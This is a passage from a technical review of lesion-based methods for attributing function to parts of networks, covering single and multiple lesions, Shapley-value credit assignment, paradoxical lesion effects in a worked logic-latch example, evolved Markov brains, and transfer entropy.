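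Lesion losses can show what each group of units does only if the lesioned groups match a division that exists in the network. The differentiated networks met this condition because the experimenters lesioned the same groups that were used in the training penalty. Lesioning random halves of these networks should nearly eliminate the gap, because each half would contain about as many Lorenz units as Rössler units.

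This also limits what the controls can show. Their two groups were arbitrary halves, so lesioning each half could cause equal losses even if the units were divided by function in some other way. Their individual units responded similarly to both outputs, which counts against a hidden division, but clustering the units by activity and lesioning each cluster would be a better test. Battista and colleagues found specialised clusters in networks trained without such a penalty, perhaps because they defined the groups after training and used tasks with different requirements.

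The gap doesn't show where the network separates the signals, either. In the differentiated networks, the weights into each output came disproportionately from its primary group, so silencing that group removes the output's direct source whether or not the group did the separating. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' method for output units could help, with one lesion cutting only a group's connections to the output and another cutting only its feedback to the rest of the network. If the first lesion caused a large loss in performance and the second caused none, that would mean the group mainly delivers the answer.

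Only 21 of 107 differentiated networks passed the accuracy threshold, against 36 of 50 controls, and the lesion results come from those that passed. The two signals were also very different. Tomoda and Yamaguti suggest two Lorenz systems with slightly different settings as a harder test, and the division might well be less clean there.

### Units for directions and units for places

Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, grouped units by what they predicted about the network's output. The agents had to find a goal on an 8 × 8 grid in which each square held a different object. The layout changed on every trial, and the agents remembered only imprecisely where the goal and a few landmarks were. They could move by choosing either a direction, such as up, or one of the neighbouring objects, which the researchers call states.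 Both kinds of choice led to the same squares.

Lan and colleagues trained 20 agents from different random starts, each with a 100-unit LSTM network. They calculated how closely each unit's activity was related to the agent's preference for each possible move. The ten units most closely related to directions became the "vector" units, and the ten most closely related to states became the "transition" units. The ten least related to either type of move served as a control. (The paper gives ten units per group where it describes the selection, but 20 in a figure caption and elsewhere in the methods.) They then set each group's activity to zero and counted the extra steps an agent needed to reach the goal.

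Silencing the vector units did more harm than silencing the transition units when agents could only choose directions, and less harm when they could only choose states. This double dissociation holds on average across 20 agents, so selecting extreme cases can't explain it. In each condition, silencing the unspecialised units did less harm than silencing the relevant specialised group.

The control lesion shows that losing just any ten units does not produce the same deficit. It is a fairly weak control, however, because Lan and colleagues chose these units for their weak relation to the moves. Ten randomly chosen units would have been a stricter test. The comparison between the two specialised groups is more convincing, because the groups were the same size and both closely related to the output, yet lesioning them had opposite effects.

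Part of the result is also unsurprising because of how they chose the units. Units that closely follow the preference for directions probably help to produce it, so silencing them should impair choices of direction. The dissociation alone therefore links the units to a type of move but is little evidence of how the agent navigates. The information in the units' activity is better evidence. Lan and colleagues could decode the positions of the agent and the goal more accurately from the vector units, and whether the agent was next to a landmark or the goal more accurately from the transition units. The unspecialised units also seemed to carry information about location, but silencing them did less harm, so finding information in a group does not show that the network relies on it.

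When agents could choose freely between the two types of move, silencing either specialised group added more steps than silencing the control group. Agents also chose directions less often after losing the vector units, and states less often after losing the transition units. This shift probably hid some of the damage, because an agent that was bad at one type of move could use the other. The two restricted conditions prevented this switching, so they are the better measure of what each lesion took away.

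### When every unit serves every behaviour

A network may not have clusters to lesion. *Neural reuse* (2010) discusses theories in which brains commonly put circuits established for one purpose to new uses, often without losing the original one. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, built an extreme case. Their simulated agent had seven rays of vision feeding two recurrently connected interneurons, which drove two motor neurons. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly copied the best agents with small random changes, optimised it both to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines and to balance a pole. The best agent scored 95.8 per cent on the first task and 95.4 per cent on the second. Unlike the multitask networks above, it had no input indicating the current task.

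Candadai and Izquierdo made no lesions, but their search over network sizes suggests what lesions would do. Two interneurons were also the minimum for either task alone. Silencing either interneuron effectively leaves a network with only one, so it should ruin both behaviours. The lesion map would then have two identical rows, and the correct conclusion would be that each behaviour needs both neurons.

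Such a map would miss most of what Candadai and Izquierdo found. Two behaviours that use the same neurons can have different attractors, share the attractors but follow different paths between them, or share some of the paths as well. All three cases would produce the same two rows. By analysing the dynamics, they found that the two behaviours partly shared both attractors and paths. For part of the time, the interneurons' activity was almost exactly the same whether the agent was catching a circle or balancing a pole.

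The behaviour differed because the agent's earlier movements had brought the circle to the edge of its field of view and the pole to the centre. From then on, the same activity kept either object lined up with a single ray. The two neurons are therefore better described as keeping an object on one ray than as catching circles or balancing poles, and nobody could have worked this out from the performance losses on the two tasks.

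## Why do lesions made one at a time misjudge a part's contribution?

Silencing one unit or group at a time measures how much worse a network performs without that part while all the others still work. This can differ greatly from what the part contributes. Another part may compensate, so that removing the first does not hurt performance, or removing a part may do harm only because it had been counteracting some other part. Both effects appear in the set-reset latch when two of its parts fail together. The performance losses below are again calculated from the latch's rule, with holds, sets and resets equally common (h = 1/3).

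### Two double lesions of the latch

Suppose we build the latch with two AND gates instead of one. Both receive the memory line and the inverter's output, and both feed the OR gate. If only one AND gate is stuck at 0, the other still passes the stored bit and the latch makes no errors. If both are stuck at 0, the stored bit never gets through, and the loss is 1/6. Because the gates are redundant, we would measure zero importance for each by lesioning them one at a time, even though the latch needs at least one of them to keep its memory.

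The inverter and the memory line of the original latch behave in the opposite way:

| Lesion | What is left of the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | S OR (Q AND NOT R) | 1 |
| Memory line read as 0 | S | 5/6 |
| Inverter stuck at 1 | S OR Q | 1/2 |
| Both | S | 5/6 |

Adding the two single losses would predict an accuracy of 1/3 for the double lesion, but the actual accuracy is 5/6. The second lesion therefore restores most of the accuracy lost to the first. With only the inverter stuck, a stored 1 keeps going round the loop because no reset can clear it. Cutting the memory line as well breaks the loop, so the output follows S again.

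This is a paradoxical lesion effect, but the second lesion raises the score without restoring the memory. It eliminates the stuck bit by removing storage altogether, and a latch with no memory scores higher than one that can never clear a 1.

### Rules of inference that fail

Physiologists found this kind of restoration in cats decades ago. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a further lesion of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the opposite side can partly restore it. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes this result, known as the Sprague effect, as one of many paradoxical effects in the literature. One proposed explanation is that competing regions inhibit each other, so the first lesion upsets the balance between them and the second restores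 it.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network connecting the thalamus and the cortex, then applied each conventional rule for assigning functions to brain structures. Every rule, including double dissociation, "readily misattributed function to structure". *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* reports the same failure in models of orienting, the turning of attention or gaze toward a stimulus.

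In the latch, a double dissociation can mislead an experimenter into the usual conclusion that two abilities are independent and belong to different parts. Suppose the experimenter scores holding a 1 and resetting. Reading the memory line as 0 abolishes holding and leaves resetting intact, while fixing the inverter at 1 does the reverse. If the usual conclusion were right, lesioning both parts would abolish both abilities. But resetting works perfectly after the double lesion, because the latch needs its inverter only to clear a 1 held by the memory line, and the lesioned line no longer holds one.

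The latch's dissociation is exact and repeatable, so it is not one of the chance results that Juola and Plunkett described. Testing more abilities would not help much because, as Fakhar and Hilgetag point out, a double dissociation also consists of lesions made one at a time and therefore cannot show how one part's effect depends on another.

Surgeons face this problem when they stimulate a site before removing brain tissue to find out whether disrupting it causes a symptom. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* warns that if stimulating a site does cause the symptom, sparing that site does not guarantee that the patient will avoid the symptom when the surgeon removes other areas. The surgeon would need to know every site associated with the symptom to be sure.

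Young and colleagues also studied a simple network that reproduced normal, damaged and paradoxically restored orienting, and its lesion effects still gave them detailed and reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions. Their method required knowledge of the connections, which they considered necessary but not sufficient. This is encouraging for artificial networks, whose connections are all available, but such a method works most easily in a simple network.

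### Predicting lesions that nobody has made

A network of ten units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of intact and lesioned units, and each further unit doubles the number. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues devised the Performance Prediction Algorithm to estimate the results of all of them from a small sample. It gives each unit a single number, its contribution, and assumes that performance depends only on the total contribution of the units that remain intact:

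$$p(m) \approx f\left(\sum_i m_i\,c_i\right)$$

Here $p(m)$ is the damaged network's performance divided by the intact network's, $m_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and $c_i$ is the unit's contribution. The sizes of the contributions add up to 1. The function $f$ is a smooth curve that may be steep, shallow or flat but never falls as the total rises.

The flat stretches let the algorithm represent some kinds of redundancy. If the latch's two AND gates each have a contribution of 1/2, the curve can have a height of 1 at totals of 1 and 1/2, and drop to 5/6 at a total of 0. This reproduces the performance for all four combinations of intact and lesioned gates, even though neither single lesion lowers performance.

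Since neither the contributions nor the curve is known at the start, the algorithm improves them in turn:

1. Give every unit a random contribution.
2. Keep the contributions fixed, and fit the best never-falling curve to the measured performances.
3. Keep the curve fixed, and adjust the contributions to reduce the squared prediction error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops shrinking.

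Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network of ten units that they had wired by hand so that simpler methods would fail. The network contained redundant units, feedback from the output unit, and two units that together switched on another unit's response. They trained the algorithm on 64 lesion patterns, with either a few units or nearly all of them missing. On 230 test patterns with all degrees of damage, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.9978.

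Two simpler measures did worse on the same network. Single lesions did not reveal the importance of units 4 to 6, whose roles overlapped. The other measure ranked units by how closely their activity followed the network's performance, and it ranked unit 9 high even though that unit had no effect on performance.

The researchers also tested their three evolved foraging controllers. The correlations between predicted and actual performance were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967. Earlier analysis had already established something about how these networks worked, so the researchers could check the contributions against it. Each network had a "command neuron" that switched the agent between modes of behaviour, and the algorithm gave this neuron a high contribution. The motor units received substantial contributions in the two networks that relied on their feedback for memory, and almost none in the third,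 which had a position sensor and needed no such feedback.

Because the algorithm assumes that the curve never falls, however, it cannot represent a part that helps or harms performance depending on the state of other parts. With the latch's inverter stuck at 1, restoring the memory line lowers accuracy from 5/6 to 1/2, but with the inverter working, restoring the line raises accuracy from 5/6 to 1. The line would need a negative contribution in the first case and a positive one in the second, but the algorithm gives it only one value. The least-squares fit to the four combinations makes that value negative and predicts an accuracy of 11/12 for the undamaged latch, whose actual accuracy is 1. The high correlations in the evolved networks therefore probably mean that strong reversals of this kind were rare in them.

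### Dividing the credit among parts

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) developed the approach into functional contribution analysis, which also chooses the contributions that best predict performance when several parts are lesioned at once. On evolved controllers, its predictions were significantly better than those from single lesions. The paper also applied the analysis to individual connections to find each controller's functional backbone.

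Contributions found in this way depend on the form of the predictor, and there is no guarantee that they are the only ones that fit. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced them with the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint payoff among the members of a group. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

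$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose we lesion all $n$ parts of a network and then restore them one at a time in some order $R$. $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts restored before part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the network's performance when only the parts in $S$ are intact. The bracket is therefore the change in performance when part $i$ is restored, and the formula averages this change over all $n!$ orders.

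The average gives equal values to interchangeable parts and zero to a part that never affects performance. The values add up to the performance of the intact network minus its performance with every part lesioned. In the latch with two AND gates, whichever gate returns first raises accuracy from 5/6 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each gate comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 1/12. Together they get credit for the full 1/6 that they provide, whereas single lesions gave them none.

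Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied this method to the worm *C. elegans*. Another team had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and counted how often the worms reached an attractive chemical. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest. The pair called ASE was the most important for every chemical. The pair called ASH had a negative value, meaning that on average worms found the attractant more often without it. This fits other experiments, which had shown that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals.

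### The self-connection in the Space Invaders network

Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to explain why unit 0's inhibitory connection to itself had seemed to matter more than the whole unit.

The network's wiring had evolved. Twelve input units, numbered from −1 downward, received a compressed description of two successive frames of the game, because a single frame does not show which way a laser shot is moving. Competition among six output units, including unit 0 for "no action", determined the agent's next action.

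Among the units, silencing inputs −1 and −9 did the most harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many parts at once, in combinations drawn from 1,000 random orders, and calculated Shapley values. By this measure, unit 0 was the most important unit, and its self-connection was the most important connection. The connection from input −4 to unit 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone made no particular difference.

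Recordings of the units' activity explained this result. Input −4 strongly excites unit 0, which drives the agent toward doing nothing. In the intact network, the self-connection inhibits unit 0 enough for the agent to choose other actions, often action 4, which depends on input −1. Without the self-connection, input −4 excites unit 0 unchecked. Inputs −1 and −4 also tend to vary in opposite directions, so action 4 has less support when the drive toward doing nothing is strong. The agent therefore does nothing too often, and its score drops.

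Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removes the excess drive and restores performance. This also explains why silencing all of unit 0 was harmless, since that lesion cuts both the self-connection and the connection from input −4. Losing the self-connection does harm only while that input is still working, just as losing the latch's inverter does harm only while its memory line is still working.

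Evolution apparently cancelled an unhelpful input by adding inhibition instead of deleting the connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag call this arrangement wasteful and suboptimal. The connection from input −4 has no known benefit, so its negative Shapley value fairly summarizes its effect.

They also measured interactions between pairs of connections by comparing the value of a pair treated as one part with the values of its members, each measured with the other lesioned. The self-connection and the input from −4 had by far the strongest positive interaction. Several other pairs met the criterion for a paradoxical effect, but that count is less reliable because the researchers used 100 orders instead of 1,000 to save computing time and, as they acknowledge, chose the cut-off for a strong interaction arbitrarily. The activity recordings independently support the result for the strongest pair.

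Fakhar and Hilgetag found a match between lost score and disturbed correlations, but it does not independently confirm the single-lesion ranking. Both measures came from the same single lesions, so neither revealed the role of the input from −4. The Shapley values showed no relation to the changes in correlation.

Unit 0's own high value is harder to interpret. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute it to the self-connection, but lesioning unit 0 always removes both the self-connection and the input from −4, which does no harm when the rest of the network is intact. The unit's high average must therefore come from networks in which other units are also missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag don't identify which of those combinations matter, so their account of the two connections is much more convincing than their ranking of the units.

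### Testing the Shapley value on the latch

In the latch, we know what each part does, so we can check whether the Shapley value gives credit where it belongs. Take only the memory line and the inverter as parts, with the lesions from the earlier table, in which the line reads as 0 and the inverter is stuck at 1. With both lesioned, accuracy is 5/6. There are just two orders in which to restore them:

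| Order | Change when the memory line returns | Change when the inverter returns |
|---|---|---|
| Memory line first | 5/6 to 1/2 (−1/3) | 1/2 to 1 (+1/2) |
| Inverter first | 5/6 to 1 (+1/6) | 5/6 to 5/6 (0) |
| **Shapley value** | **−1/12** | **+1/4** |

The inverter scores +1/4, while the memory line, the only part that carries the stored bit from one step to the next, has a negative score. The calculation is correct. Half of the average comes from a latch with a stuck inverter, where a working memory line hurts performance more than it helps in a healthy latch.

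Fakhar and Hilgetag explain a negative value as the amount by which a part, on average, prevents the network from performing better. The latch's memory line has a negative value, but an intact latch is always right, and cutting the line lowers its performance by 1/6. The negative value describes an average over damaged latches, so it is a poor guide to whether removing the line would help an intact one.

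The sign of the memory line's value also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the line itself. If a proportion h of the steps are holds, the line's value is h/2 − 1/4, which is negative when h is below 1/2 and positive when it is above. The inverter's value stays at 1/4. At h = 1/3, the memory line's value is −1/12, but if the lesion fixes the inverter at 0 instead of 1, both parts have a value of +1/12. Adding the AND gate and the OR gate to the original analysis, with lesions that fix each at 0, changes the memory line's value to +1/72. The inverter's value is then 1/8, the AND gate's 1/72 and the OR gate's 25/72.

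Part of the trouble is that averaging discards the interactions. Kaufman and colleagues describe a second method, the functional influence network, that keeps them. It expresses performance as a sum with a separate weight for every set of parts. For the latch's memory line and inverter, the full sum is

$$F = \frac{5}{6} - \frac{1}{3}M + \frac{1}{2}MI$$

where $M$ and $I$ are 1 if the memory line and the inverter are intact, and 0 if they are lesioned. The memory line lowers accuracy by 1/3 on its own but raises it by 1/6 overall when the inverter is intact. The Shapley value splits the weight of 1/2 equally between the two parts, which gives the memory line −1/3 + 1/4 = −1/12 and hides the reversal.

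The full sum has $2^n$ terms for $n$ parts, so Kaufman and colleagues keep only the largest. For five genes involved in DNA repair in yeast, they reduced 32 terms to six. All six contained *RAD18*, so in this simplified description yeast without *RAD18* has no repair ability, whatever the state of the other four genes. This description is more informative than a ranking with *RAD18* at or near the top. The pruning also removed one gene, *CTF18*, even though its Shapley value was 4 per cent of the total.

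Neither method would reveal that the inverter computes NOT R. The term $\frac{1}{2}MI$ shows that the inverter matters only if the memory line works, but many different circuits could produce the same term. Fakhar and Hilgetag write that the Shapley value "by default does not reveal mechanisms", and they recommend it as a way to choose which parts to examine more closely. In their own network, it led them to a connection that single lesions had missed, and they then found the mechanism from the recordings. In the latch, an experimenter using it this way would examine the inverter first, and would miss the memory line if they stopped there.

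### What multi-lesions cost

Exact Shapley values for the 51 connections of the Space Invaders network would require about 2.3 quadrillion lesion patterns. Sampling 1,000 lesioning orders for the units and 1,000 for the connections reduced this to roughly 70,000 patterns. The network played 16 games with each pattern, about 1.1 million in all. That is only about twice as many games as the single lesions needed, because the researchers repeated each single lesion many more times.

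The number of tests grows with the number of parts, since every order requires about one test per part. Running 1,000 orders would require 2.5 million damaged networks for the 2,500 connections in one of Jarne and Laje's networks, and about 260 million for the 261,632 recurrent connections in one of Senthil and Chaudhuri's. Zavaglia and colleagues consider the sampling method suitable for up to about 100 parts. In a larger network, the experimenter would have to group units, and then the results can be no better than the grouping. Reducing the number of orders from 1,000 to 100, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did for their pairs, makes the random error about three times as large.

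Training a predictor takes less work than testing every combination of lesions. Zavaglia and colleagues used one to analyse 148 stroke patients, whose injuries covered only some of the 256 possible combinations of damage to eight regions on each side of the brain. Kaufman and colleagues argue that a Shapley value can be more accurate than the predictions used to calculate it, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This is true if the predictor is unbiased, but redundancy can easily introduce a bias. If no experiment ever lesioned both of the latch's AND gates at once, every training example would show perfect accuracy, and nothing in the data would lead the predictor to predict a loss when both were missing. The error would affect both gates in the same direction, so averaging would not remove it.

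These combinations may also not be the right ones to average. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to each number of surviving parts, so with 51 connections, the ordinary single lesion, which leaves the other 50 intact, gets only 1/51 of the weight in a connection's value. About half of the weight goes to networks in which at least half of the other connections are missing. That may suit someone studying how a network copes with widespread damage, but someone who wants to understand the working network has less reason to care what a connection does when so many others are missing, and might do better to measure all single and double lesions and examine the largest interactions directly.

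### Neurons that are necessary only together

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied interactions of this kind in computer models of the fruit fly's nervous system, based on maps of its real connections. They searched for small sets of neurons that are sufficient for a task, and measured how removing one neuron changes the effect of removing another. Their measure for neurons $i$ and $j$, written here as $g_{ij}$, is

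$$g_{ij} = D(\varnothing) + D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$$

where $D$ is the loss of performance after removing the neurons in the brackets, and $D(\varnothing)$ is the loss before removing either. If $g_{ij}$ is positive, losing both neurons costs more than the two single losses added together. The latch's two AND gates have a value of +1/6. (The sign is the opposite of Fakhar and Hilgetag's, so redundancy is positive here and negative in their analysis.)

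A negative value can mean either that one lesion undoes damage from the other or that the damage had already reached its limit. The latch's memory line (read as 0) and inverter (stuck at 1) give −1/2 because the double lesion undoes most of the damage from the stuck inverter. An OR gate stuck at 0 and an inverter stuck at 1 also give −1/2, but in that case each lesion alone reduces accuracy to 1/2 and the pair does no further harm. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to look at the separate losses from each lesion alone and from both together.

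Mahdavi and colleagues demonstrated positive interactions in artificial systems that they had built to be redundant. Their main test on a fly model seemed to give the opposite result. It used a walking simulation with 4,604 neurons, from which another team had extracted a circuit of 148: one neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. The circuit kept up an adequate walking rhythm in all 32 random settings of the model's parameters, but in none of them after any one of the three interneurons was removed. Single lesions therefore detected all three, and no neuron in the circuit was compensating for the loss of another.

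The picture changes with the addition of a fourth interneuron, number 86, which is not in the published circuit. These are the average losses on a scale from 0 to 1, with neurons 277 and 617 always present:

| | Neuron 86 present | Neuron 86 absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Neuron 1167 present** | 0.0004 | 0.017 |
| **Neuron 1167 absent** | 0.078 | 0.912 |

The paper's figures imply an interaction of about +0.82 between these two neurons (0.0004 + 0.912 − 0.017 − 0.078), though the paper doesn't calculate it. In the circuit that contains both, removing either one does little harm, but removing both destroys the rhythm. Neuron 86 replaces neuron 1167 less well than neuron 1167 replaces it, since the loss without neuron 1167 is 0.078, slightly above the limit of 0.05 that the researchers set for a sufficient circuit. Even so, neuron 1167 looks indispensable only because the published circuit leaves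 out neuron 86, which could largely replace it.

Mahdavi and colleagues report an interaction of −0.89 between neurons 277 and 617, but only about −0.06 to −0.10 for the other pairs. In the circuit of 148 neurons, every pair among the three interneurons should be near −0.9, because losing one is as bad as losing two. The weaker values would make sense if the researchers measured them in the full model, where neuron 86 is present and removing neuron 1167 does little damage. Mahdavi and colleagues caution that an earlier version of their program had a sign error, and that other researchers should reproduce the sizes of these interactions. The sum for neurons 86 and 1167 uses only the measured losses, so it doesn't depend on that part of the program.

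Finding such a pair without knowing where to look would be difficult, because the full model has more than ten million pairs of neurons and the interaction was exactly zero in all 24 pairs that the researchers drew at random from the rest of the network. One of their search methods removes neurons in large groups and splits a group only if its removal causes a failure. When it finds two groups that it can safely remove separately, it tests whether it can also remove them together. This check failed 73 per cent of the time in artificial systems with a redundant pair, but never in artificial systems whose parts contributed independently. A failed check narrows the search to two groups that compensate for each other, and an experimenter could then test the pairs one by one.

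## What do gate-by-gate studies add to the lesion score?

Lesioning two parts together can show that one can compensate for the loss of the other, but not what either computes. To learn that, researchers have to examine the parts' internal workings. Gated networks are well suited to this because researchers can compare the performance lost when a gate is removed with what the gate does.

Researchers use "gate" for two things. A logic gate applies a fixed rule such as AND or NOT to binary inputs, like the gates of the set-reset latch. A multiplicative gate is a learned factor, usually between 0 and 1, that controls how much of a signal gets through, whatever the signal stands for. An experimenter can look up a logic gate's rule before making any lesion, but has to record a multiplicative gate's value while the network is running because it changes with the input.

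### Brains that evolve from logic gates

A Markov brain is a small recurrent network of binary nodes and logic gates. At every time step, each gate reads the current values of some nodes and writes its result to the same or other nodes, so the nodes' next values depend only on their current ones. A node resets to 0 unless a gate writes a 1 to it, so it can store information across time steps only if gates feed its value back to it, directly or through other nodes.

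An evolutionary search designs a Markov brain's circuit by changing its genome, a list of numbers that specifies the gates, their rules and their connections. As with a trained network, nobody plans the result, but we can still identify every gate, as in the latch, by reading the genome.

In *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018) evolved Markov brains to detect motion. Each brain had two neighbouring sensors, two output nodes and 12 hidden nodes, and every gate had two inputs and one output. The sensors received a pattern at each of two consecutive steps, which makes 16 possible inputs. Three of these counted as motion in the preferred direction, three as motion in the opposite direction and ten as stationary. The brain signalled the preferred direction by firing both output nodes, stationary by firing one and the opposite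 direction by firing neither.

The researchers ran the search 100 times, and 75 of the resulting brains classified all 16 inputs correctly. They then deleted each gate in turn, retested the brain, and called the gate essential if the score fell and redundant if it did not. The 75 brains had between two and ten essential gates, with a mean of 4.82, and a larger number of redundant ones. All 75 give the same answers to the same inputs, so the number of essential gates depends on the circuit and not just on the task.

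### What a knockout score captures

A circuit of four gates can do this task, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the values of the left and right sensors at the first step, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ their values at the second. Two COPY gates store $L_1$ and $R_1$ in hidden nodes for one step. An AND gate then writes $L_1 \text{ AND } R_2$ to one output node, and a NAND gate writes $\text{NOT}(R_1 \text{ AND } L_2)$ to the other. Both outputs fire for motion from left to right, neither fires for motion from right to left, and exactly one fires otherwise.

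Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues' brains earned 10 points for each moving input and 3 for each stationary one, which makes 90 in all. These are the losses when one gate of the four-gate circuit is missing, calculated from the gates' rules and not taken from their experiment:

| Deleted gate | Inputs it gets wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| COPY, left sensor | 4 of 16 | 37% |
| COPY, right sensor | 4 of 16 | 37% |
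| AND | 4 of 16 | 37% |
| NAND | 12 of 16 | 63% |

By this measure, the NAND gate matters far more than the AND gate, although the two compute opposite functions. The difference comes from the replacement value, because a node that has lost its gate stays at 0. The AND gate already outputs 0 for 12 of the 16 inputs, but the NAND gate does so for only four. Removing the AND gate also causes exactly the same errors as removing the left COPY gate, so the scores can't distinguish them, although their rules show that the AND gate compares signals and the COPY gate stores one.

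If evolution duplicated every gate, as in the latch with two AND gates, the circuit would have eight gates and none would be essential. The number of essential gates is therefore a poor estimate of how many gates the task needs. A brain with only two essential gates probably relied on others that had backups. The label "redundant" is also imprecise, because it covers both gates with a working substitute and gates that do nothing.

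To find out why their brains had so many spare gates, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues wrote a simple perfect detector by hand and let 100 populations evolve from it. The brains gained essential gates even though the score could not improve. The total loss over all single-gate deletions, calculated as the average loss times the number of gates, was generally lower than in the handwritten ancestor, though some brains became more fragile. Evolution seems to have distributed the function across more gates, so that performance depended less on a typical one.

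The evolved brains probably had spare gates because mutations often destroyed gates, so a brain that could survive losing one left more working offspring. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues point out that their mutation rate was very high and that extra gates carried no penalty. A network trained in the ordinary way isn't selected to survive damage, so it need not have as many spares.

### Comparing lesions with recorded activity

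Many neuroscientists infer influence from recordings instead of lesions. One popular measure is transfer entropy, which is meant to capture the direction in which information flows. From node X to node Y, over one time step, it is

$$TE_{X \to Y} = H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, X_t)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the first quantity in the brackets when the ones after the bar are known. If knowing X makes Y's next value easier to predict than knowing Y's own present value does, the transfer entropy is above zero.

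In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) tested transfer entropy on Markov brains that had evolved to perform their task perfectly, 98 on motion detection and 71 on sound localisation. In the sound task, a sound reached two "ears" at slightly different times, and the brain had to identify which of five directions it came from.

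One study used knockouts to identify the essential gates, then calculated how much of each gate's information flow transfer entropy would miss. For an AND gate with random inputs, the output carries 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Transfer entropy attributes 0.31 bits to each input, which leaves 0.19 bits unaccounted for. For an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, transfer entropy is zero for both inputs. The two inputs together determine the output completely, but knowing only one leaves 0 and 1 equally likely. The missing flow across all the essential gates in a brain averaged 1.33 bits for motion detection and 2.39 bits for sound localisation.

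Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then recorded every node during every possible trial and counted any transfer entropy above zero as an influence. They compared the results with a map of true influences that they had derived from the wiring and the gates' rules:

| Average per brain | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true influences detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| True influences detected | 13.1 | 21.5 |
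| False influences detected | 15.2 | 34.4 |

More than half of the influences it detected did not exist. The false-alarm rates were only 6.4 and 15.0 per cent because they are measured against all the unconnected pairs of nodes, and most pairs are unconnected. Some inferred influences ran in the wrong direction, which can happen when a periodic signal creates accidental correlations. These errors arose even though the nodes were noise-free and the record was complete, conditions that no brain recording meets. A stricter threshold than zero would remove some false alarms but also lose some true influences.

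The map came from wiring and logic, not from knockout scores, so the study does not directly compare lesions with transfer entropy, but the two would disagree in some cases. Fixing one input of an XOR gate at 0 makes the gate's output wrong whenever that input should have been 1, so a lesion reveals an influence that transfer entropy misses. Conversely, if two nodes follow the same sensor and one lags a step behind, the earlier node predicts the later one even if no gate connects them. Transfer entropy can then indicate an influence, while a lesion of the earlier node leaves the later one unchanged.

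When a network has duplicated gates, transfer entropy can detect a real connection whose removal doesn't reduce performance. An experimenter who trusted the lesion score would wrongly conclude that the connection carried no signal. Transfer entropy and lesioning fail for different reasons, so a disagreement between them is a good place to start examining the gates.

### Telling a constant from a stored value

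In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) learned more from lesions by systematically varying the replacement value. Their Markov brains steered simulated agents through a maze of walls, each with one door. A sensor showed whether the next door lay to the right, but only while the agent stood in a doorway. To use this signal, the agent had to remember it until the next wall.

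The brains had 12 binary variables: six sensors, two motors and four internal nodes. The researchers made four knockouts for each variable. In two, every gate that read the variable received a fixed value, either 0 or 1, whatever its true value. In the other two, every attempt to write to the variable produced a fixed 0 or 1. Separating reading from writing distinguishes sensors from motors. Write knockouts have no effect on sensors, because the world sets their values, but read knockouts do. If no gate reads a motor, only write knockouts affect it.

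The pair of read knockouts also distinguishes a constant from a value that changes. Some brains keep a variable permanently at 1, for example, because this selects a useful row in a gate's table. Replacing it with 1 when a gate reads it changes nothing, while replacing it with 0 lowers the score. If a variable stores or processes information, both replacements should lower the score, since each is wrong part of the time. An experimenter who only replaced signals with 0 would find a loss in both cases and could mistake the constant for a memory.

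If performance drops whether a variable is fixed at 0 or at 1, the variable may store information or only process it. The latch's inverter, for example, stores nothing, yet fixing its output at either value lowers performance. A variable that changes can look constant if the gates that read it ignore it whenever it is 0. Whether a variable is constant also depends on the performance test, because the latch's inverter never changes in a test without resets. Recording the variable during the same trials would show whether it changes, and the wiring would show whether gates feed its value back.

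Edlund and colleagues deleted whole gates, but redundant gates masked some of the results. They therefore knocked out single entries in each gate's table, so that the gate failed for one combination of inputs and worked normally for the rest. They combined these results with how often each combination occurred to work out what the gate contributed.

Their best brain reached 88 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 93 per cent for their hand-written controller. The brain had 17 gates, nine of them useful, including two redundant pairs. Of its four internal nodes, only node 9 mattered. A signal for "right" set node 9 to 0 and the absence of that signal set it to 1. A feedback connection then kept the value until the agent reached the next wall and turned. After that, the brain reused node 9 and tracked the agent's direction through one of the motors.

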